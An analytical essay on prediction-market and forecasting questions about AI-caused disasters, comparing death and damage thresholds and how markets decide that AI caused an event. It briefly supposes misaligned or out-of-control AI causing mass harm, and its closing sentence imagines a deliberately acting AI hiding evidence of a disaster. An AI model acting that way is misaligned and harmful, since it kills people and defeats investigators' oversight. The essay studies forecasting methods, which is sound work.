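Several of the best-known forecasts combine deaths with financial losses. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, each death counts as $10 million of losses, so an incident qualifies if it kills 100 people, or if it kills 50 and does $500 million of damage. On October 30, 2025, its 71 traders put the chance of such an incident by the end of 2030 at 71%.

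The 71% had not changed since July, but traders now expected the incident to happen later. On July 12, Manifold showed a 15% chance that it would happen by the end of 2025 and a 34% chance by the end of 2026. By October 30, these had fallen to 8% and 25%.

Metaculus has two questions about AI malfunctions before 2032, which appear beside *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). In October 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, they put the chance at 40%, up from 25% early that year. A Manifold market on 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 stood at 32% in early 2025.

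None of these figures is a forecast of deaths. The chance that at least one of two things happens is

P(deaths or damage) = P(deaths) + P(damage) − P(both),

and the total alone doesn't reveal the parts. A 71% chance of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage is compatible with a 70% chance of 100 deaths, and also with a 5% chance. One trader asked whether the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed millions of computers, would have counted if a chatbot had written the bug. An outage like that can cost billions of dollars without killing 100 people.

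Dividing the damage by the deaths gives a rough idea of which is easier to reach. The table's first row is the forecast for 2050 by the AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

| Forecast | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2050 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 62% |
| Metaculus, before 2032 | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | 40% |
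| Metaculus, before 2032 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 80% |
| Manifold, by the end of 2030 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 71% |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 32% |

The damage threshold per death varies by a factor of 20,000. At the top of the table, a single plane crash could reach the death threshold, while only an enormous disaster would cause $100 billion in damage. At the bottom, any disaster that killed a million people would almost certainly cause more than $100 billion in damage, so the death threshold adds almost nothing to the probability, and the 32% is effectively a forecast of whether damage will exceed $100 billion. That market doesn't explicitly exclude falls in share prices, although its creator presumably meant more direct damage. In January 2025, investors' reaction to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the value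 of technology shares by roughly $1 trillion, ten times the threshold.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a similar threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. Such harm could be, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of 10% or more, assuming nobody takes extra precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%.

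These figures seem too high to be forecasts of a million deaths. The experts also put the risk from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even with precautions, and they are very unlikely to have meant that job losses from AI would kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on only one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The forecasts use thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the institute warns that "these are not forecasts of deaths alone."

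Newer Manifold markets don't isolate deaths either. In December 2025, three traders on Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* gave a 64% chance that AI would cause no more than 100 deaths or $100 million in damage within any three days by 2027. The market's expected value was still 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, mostly because the traders gave a 5% chance to an enormous disaster. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers only financial damage. In May 2026, its 26 traders gave a 25% chance that an AI out of control would do more than $100 million in damage that year.

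### What the LEAP panel expects

The median superforecaster in LEAP put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

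If the event happens at all, both groups gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. An incident that kills 100 people also kills 50, so the experts' figures imply at most about a 16% chance that AI kills 100 people in one incident by 2030. If Manifold's traders agreed, at least 55 percentage points of their 71% would have to come from incidents that cost over $1 billion but kill fewer than 100 people.

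The traders may simply be more pessimistic than the experts. Scrooge McDuck's 78% for 100 deaths before 2040 is higher than the experts' figure for 2050, even though it requires twice as many deaths and can't be met by a dollar threshold instead. The experts also give a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the Manifold price for a billion deaths before 2040 was 7%. The AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard give a median of 6% for a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is closer to the Manifold price.

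The superforecasters' 70% is surprising because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the AI experts did. Attitudes may have changed in the four years between the two projects, but they need not have, since a forecaster can expect AI to kill 50 people and still doubt that it will kill 800 million.

### Two questions that resolved No

Two Metaculus questions about possible AI cyberattack disasters have resolved No, as forecasters expected. In one, dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. The final forecast was 0.5%, with 84 forecasters. The other, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), was about attacks in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played an important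 part. Its final forecast was 0.4%, with 132 forecasters.

Those final forecasts are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because by late December 2024 the deadline was about to pass. Even much earlier forecasts would be weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster had given each attack a 1% chance and another had given each a 10% chance. Two No answers would favor the first by a factor of only (0.99/0.90)², or about 1.2. It would take about 24 such questions, all independent and all resolving No, to favor the first by ten to one. Neither question required anyone to die, so they are an even weaker test of the forecasts of mass deaths.

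## How a question decides that AI caused a disaster

Metaculus could easily resolve its two cyberattack questions because no such attack happened. After a disaster, somebody would have to decide whether AI had caused it, and disasters usually have several causes. Suppose a laboratory makes a virus, an AI model suggests the mutations that make it deadly, a careless technician lets it out, and ten million people die. Whether that counts as an AI disaster depends on the question, because almost every question defines causation differently.

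### The tests

The Ragnarök series uses the shortest test, attributing a catastrophe to AI if it results "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. This seems to allow only one cause per catastrophe, but the test includes no method for ranking causes when a virus, an AI model and a technician all contribute. The question's title also refers to an AI "failure-mode". If autonomous weapons killed a tenth of humanity while following orders, that would be a deployment of AI, but arguably not a failure of it.

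Scrooge McDuck's markets on Manifold also require AI to be the main cause, and the AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following orders from someone authorized to give them.

lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, takes a different approach. The fall must have been extremely unlikely to happen without substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The question, which stood at 2% with 76 forecasters in October 2025, comes from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study that looked for events that would change forecasters' minds about extinction by AI. Their definition requires AI to be "a proximate cause", which leaves room for others.

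In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same test to nuclear weapons and gave a way to check it. If the weapons could have failed unexpectedly without making the disaster much less likely, they were not a proximate cause. More than one thing can pass this test. If a faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war, both the AI and the warheads pass, because the deaths would not have happened without either one. Under the one-year limit, a pathogen that AI designed two years before its release might not count.

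Other questions are about what went wrong with the AI. Two Metaculus questions cover events "precipitated by AI malfunction" and count an event only if the AI behaved unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered the AI to cause and disasters due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI.

The "rogue AI" markets on Manifold are stricter. They count a disaster only if the operators were unable to predict what the AI would do. They exclude deaths from human decisions where AI was only a tool or assistant, and incidents whose risks the operators knew about and ignored. Taken literally, the last rule could exclude the kind of disaster the markets are about. Their background section cites researchers' warnings that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, so if such an AI killed a million people, a NO holder could argue that the operators had known the risk.

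Two Manifold markets depend on whether AI is to blame. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, based on a category of harm from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, requires an official report or a major news organization to name AI as a primary cause. People may share the blame, but human error can't be the only cause. The suggested test for *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, which copies a question by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, is who is legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse would count if an AI designed the bridge and no human reviewed it, but not if an engineer reviewed and approved the design, because the engineer would then be at fault.

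Fault depends on customs and laws, which can change. On the Manifold market *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable*, Rob Bensinger asked whether a hundred deaths from errors by AI medical assistants would count. The creator first answered no, because "humans presently take attribution for those". If courts began to blame the software, the same deaths might count.

### Five cases

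Oleg Eterevsky, who created the Manifold market on incidents that kill 100 people or cost $1 billion, has given the most detailed rulings. In his market, an incident counts only if it resulted directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI.

The table applies all these tests to five cases but ignores the number of deaths each question requires. In the first three cases, the AI does what its users want. "Ruling" marks an answer from a market's creator, and "open" means the criteria don't settle the case. The other answers are interpretations of the criteria.

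| Question or market | Pathogen designed with AI | Bomb made with a chatbot's help | Autonomous weapon obeying orders | Faulty AI code that a person approved | Deaths across a self-driving fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök | Open | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| Fall below 5,000 people | If AI was essential | If AI was essential | If AI was essential | Open | Open |
| AI malfunction | No | No | No | Open | Open |
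| Scrooge McDuck | Undecided (ruling) | Open | No, if authorized | Open | If one AI problem caused them |
| Rogue AI | No | No | No | No | If operators couldn't foresee them |
| MIT | Open | Open | If a report blames AI | Open | Yes (ruling) |
| Carlini | Open | Open | Open | No | Yes, within three days |
| $1 billion or 100 deaths | Open | Only if AI invented a much stronger bomb (ruling) | No | Probably no (ruling) | No |

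When a trader asked Scrooge McDuck about the pathogen, he replied on Manifold that he had not decided. He would be less inclined to count the pandemic if the laboratory had a poor safety record or its staff had made an obvious blunder, and more inclined if the AI's contribution explained why the virus was so infectious and deadly. These seem like the right factors to consider, but investigators might need years to establish them. People still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

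Eterevsky ruled that a terrorist bombing doesn't count as an AI-caused disaster if ChatGPT helps build an ordinary bomb that the terrorists could have built from a manual, but does count if ChatGPT invents a new type with a much bigger explosion. He also ruled in February 2025 that a disaster doesn't count if AI serves only as a research assistant, without control of the planning. The two rulings conflict if a terrorist plans an attack alone and asks a chatbot to invent a better bomb.

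Eterevsky told the trader who asked about the CrowdStrike outage that he was hesitant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. He reasoned that programmers routinely use autocomplete and nobody blames it for their bugs.

A question can count an AI-caused disaster even when the AI saves lives overall. The creator of the MIT market ruled that a self-driving fleet's deaths count once they reach 1,000, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 10,000 every three days. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and were ten times as safe, they would still kill about 1,000 people every three days, while saving about 9,000. The Carlini market would record those 1,000 deaths as a disaster.

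### One event, two answers

Suppose AI-controlled military drones kill 2,000 soldiers in one battle on a general's orders, and a government report names the AI as a primary cause. The MIT market would resolve YES because its criteria list weapons among the systems that count. Scrooge McDuck's market on 1,000 deaths would resolve NO because the AI was following authorized orders. One trader on the MIT market bought YES and linked to a *New York Times* article about AI weapons in Ukraine.

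Or suppose a hospital's AI gives 150 patients fatal doses because staff skipped the checks that their contract required. A trader put a similar case to Eterevsky, who called it "a clear YES". The Metaculus malfunction question has the same threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion but excludes this kind of negligence, so it should resolve No. Its probability was nevertheless higher, at 80% compared with 71%. The Metaculus question runs for an extra year, which may explain the difference, but forecasters may also be giving little attention to the detailed resolution criteria.

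Traders have already argued about the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, the US soldier who blew up the truck, had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. He shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person to die.

The argument took place on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. ProjectVictory created it as an alternative to Manifold's earlier market about the first "real AI safety incident", and meant it to be unambiguous. ProjectVictory had complained on the earlier market that that market's creator would judge the outcome by loose criteria, and that many of the creator's past resolutions were questionable.

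William Gunn, a trader, replied that AI's role in an incident is never direct and unambiguous, and that the market's title might as well start with "Will I believe that...". He pointed out that a public repository of AI incidents already listed the bombing, so if it didn't count as misuse leading to a death, traders needed to know why. ProjectVictory agreed that the bombing could be called an AI safety incident but thought it fitted none of the market's categories. The solution was a new category for "another" deadly crime planned with a language model, which excluded the bombing.

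Gunn seems to have been right that no wording would remove the need for judgment. ProjectVictory would accept official confirmation that AI was directly involved, for example by writing the faulty code. It did not require proof that the incident would have been impossible without AI, because that "would require unreasonable amounts of speculation". Eterevsky requires that the incident would not have happened without AI, and he hesitated over whether faulty code written by AI would count. ProjectVictory's test is easier to apply, but it counts cases where AI made little difference.

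### Causes that add up to more than 100%

If every catastrophe has one principal cause, the Ragnarök forecasts for the different causes should add up to 100%. An undated tally of the seven Community Predictions comes to 132%. The tally must date from after December 2021, when Tamay Besiroglu opened the question on "other risks". By late 2025, the total had fallen to about 113%.

| Cause, if a catastrophe occurs | Undated tally | Autumn 2024, median | Autumn 2024, mean | Late 2025, median (forecasters) |
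|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 35% | 40.2% | 27% (433) |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 26% | 30.3% | 22% (272) |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 27% | 29.4% | 22.8% (225) |
| Other risks | 21% | – | – | 20.6% (33) |
| Natural pandemic | 11% | – | – | 9% (77) |
| Climate or geoengineering | 6% | 5% | 18.5% | 10% (283) |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | – | – | 2% (183) |
| Total of the figures shown | 132% | 93% | 118.4% | 113.4% |

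The late-2025 figure for nuclear war comes from a copy of the question saved at an unknown date that year, so the last total may mix forecasts from different months.

Using medians hides some of the excess over 100% rather than causing it. Metaculus warns that the medians in a group of related questions "are not constrained to sum to 100%", even if only one of the outcomes can happen. The means would add up to 100% if the same people answered every question and each person's forecasts added up to 100%. But in autumn 2024 the means for just four causes came to 118%, compared with 93% for their medians. On Besiroglu's climate question, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high forecasts.

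Differences in who answered each question probably explain more. In late 2025, only 33 people had answered the question on other risks, and they may be unusually worried about those risks. Without that question, the total would be 93%. In autumn 2024, 368 people had answered Besiroglu's AI question and 219 his biotechnology question. Suppose the 219 answered both. Excluding the other 149 people's AI forecasts would bring the sum of the four means down to 100% only if those 149 averaged 67% and the 219 averaged 22%. Opinions on AI are divided enough for that to be possible, but a total of 100% would leave nothing for pandemics, nanotechnology and other risks.

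A reader of Besiroglu's forecasts suggested that there could be several catastrophes by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060, so more than one cause could be right. If catastrophes are independent and the chance of at least one is 35%, the seven forecasts should add up to about 118%. This could explain a total of 113% but not 132%. However, the questions ask whether "it" will be due to AI, so many forecasters may be thinking of a single catastrophe.

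The remaining explanation is that causes overlap, and forecasters count an engineered pandemic under both AI and biotechnology. When Samotsvety forecast wars with more than a million deaths, one forecaster warned that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. Manifold has a market on which disaster will happen next. If AI sets off another kind of disaster on the list, the market resolves equally to AI and to whatever did most of the harm.

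The totals can't show how much each explanation contributes, but correcting them would have a fairly small effect. Scaling the late-2025 forecasts to total 100% would cut the AI share from 27% to 24%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 9.5% to 8.3%. Deciding what counts as caused by AI could change the forecast much more.

The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel disagreed in 2026 about how much of the risk of catastrophe to attribute to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who attributed more of it to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this argument and saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

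Entanglement is a weak argument for attributing a high share of catastrophes to AI. Electricity is involved in almost every modern disaster too, but people don't usually call it the cause. The survey asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI, so AI's presence in a country's military computers isn't enough. The argument is stronger if it means that AI will make wars and pandemics much more likely, because many of them would then not have happened without it. Even so, AI might not count as their principal cause under the Ragnarök questions.

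### Who decides, and who would be left

Metaculus administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question is unclear. If investigators never found out whether AI had helped to design a virus, the AI question would be Ambiguous. If they found that it had, but people could not agree on whether the deaths resulted "principally" from AI, the administrators might annul the question. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people with the authority to decide.

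Under the MIT market's criteria on Manifold, the creator or moderators judge the balance of evidence in good faith. Eterevsky promised not to bet on his own market, which removes one reason to distrust his rulings. He planned to resolve a year as N/A if it had only borderline incidents. A trader asked him to resolve to a percentage instead, because traders would lose their profits under N/A. Eterevsky said he would try to decide YES or NO and might use 50% if he couldn't. He thought finer percentages were too subjective.

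How a question treats borderline cases can change the forecast even when forecasters agree about the risk. Suppose that, if a catastrophe occurs, there is a 20% chance that AI is clearly to blame, a 50% chance that it clearly isn't, and a 30% chance that the case is mixed. If mixed cases resolve No, the right forecast for the AI share is 20%. If they resolve Yes, it is 50%, and if they resolve at 50%, it is 35%. If Metaculus annuls them, only the clear cases are scored, so forecasters who expect this can ignore the mixed cases and forecast 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

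Bensinger thinks very few people expect Manifold to still exist in a world where AI has killed a billion people, even though about seven billion would be left to resolve the question. The market's creator agreed to add a warning about this. Scrooge McDuck's markets resolve YES once there is a consensus that the disaster happened. Reaching that consensus would take working laboratories, access to the AI company's records and governments willing to share what they knew, all of which might be hard to find after such a disaster. If the AI had acted deliberately and was still running, it might also have hidden the evidence.
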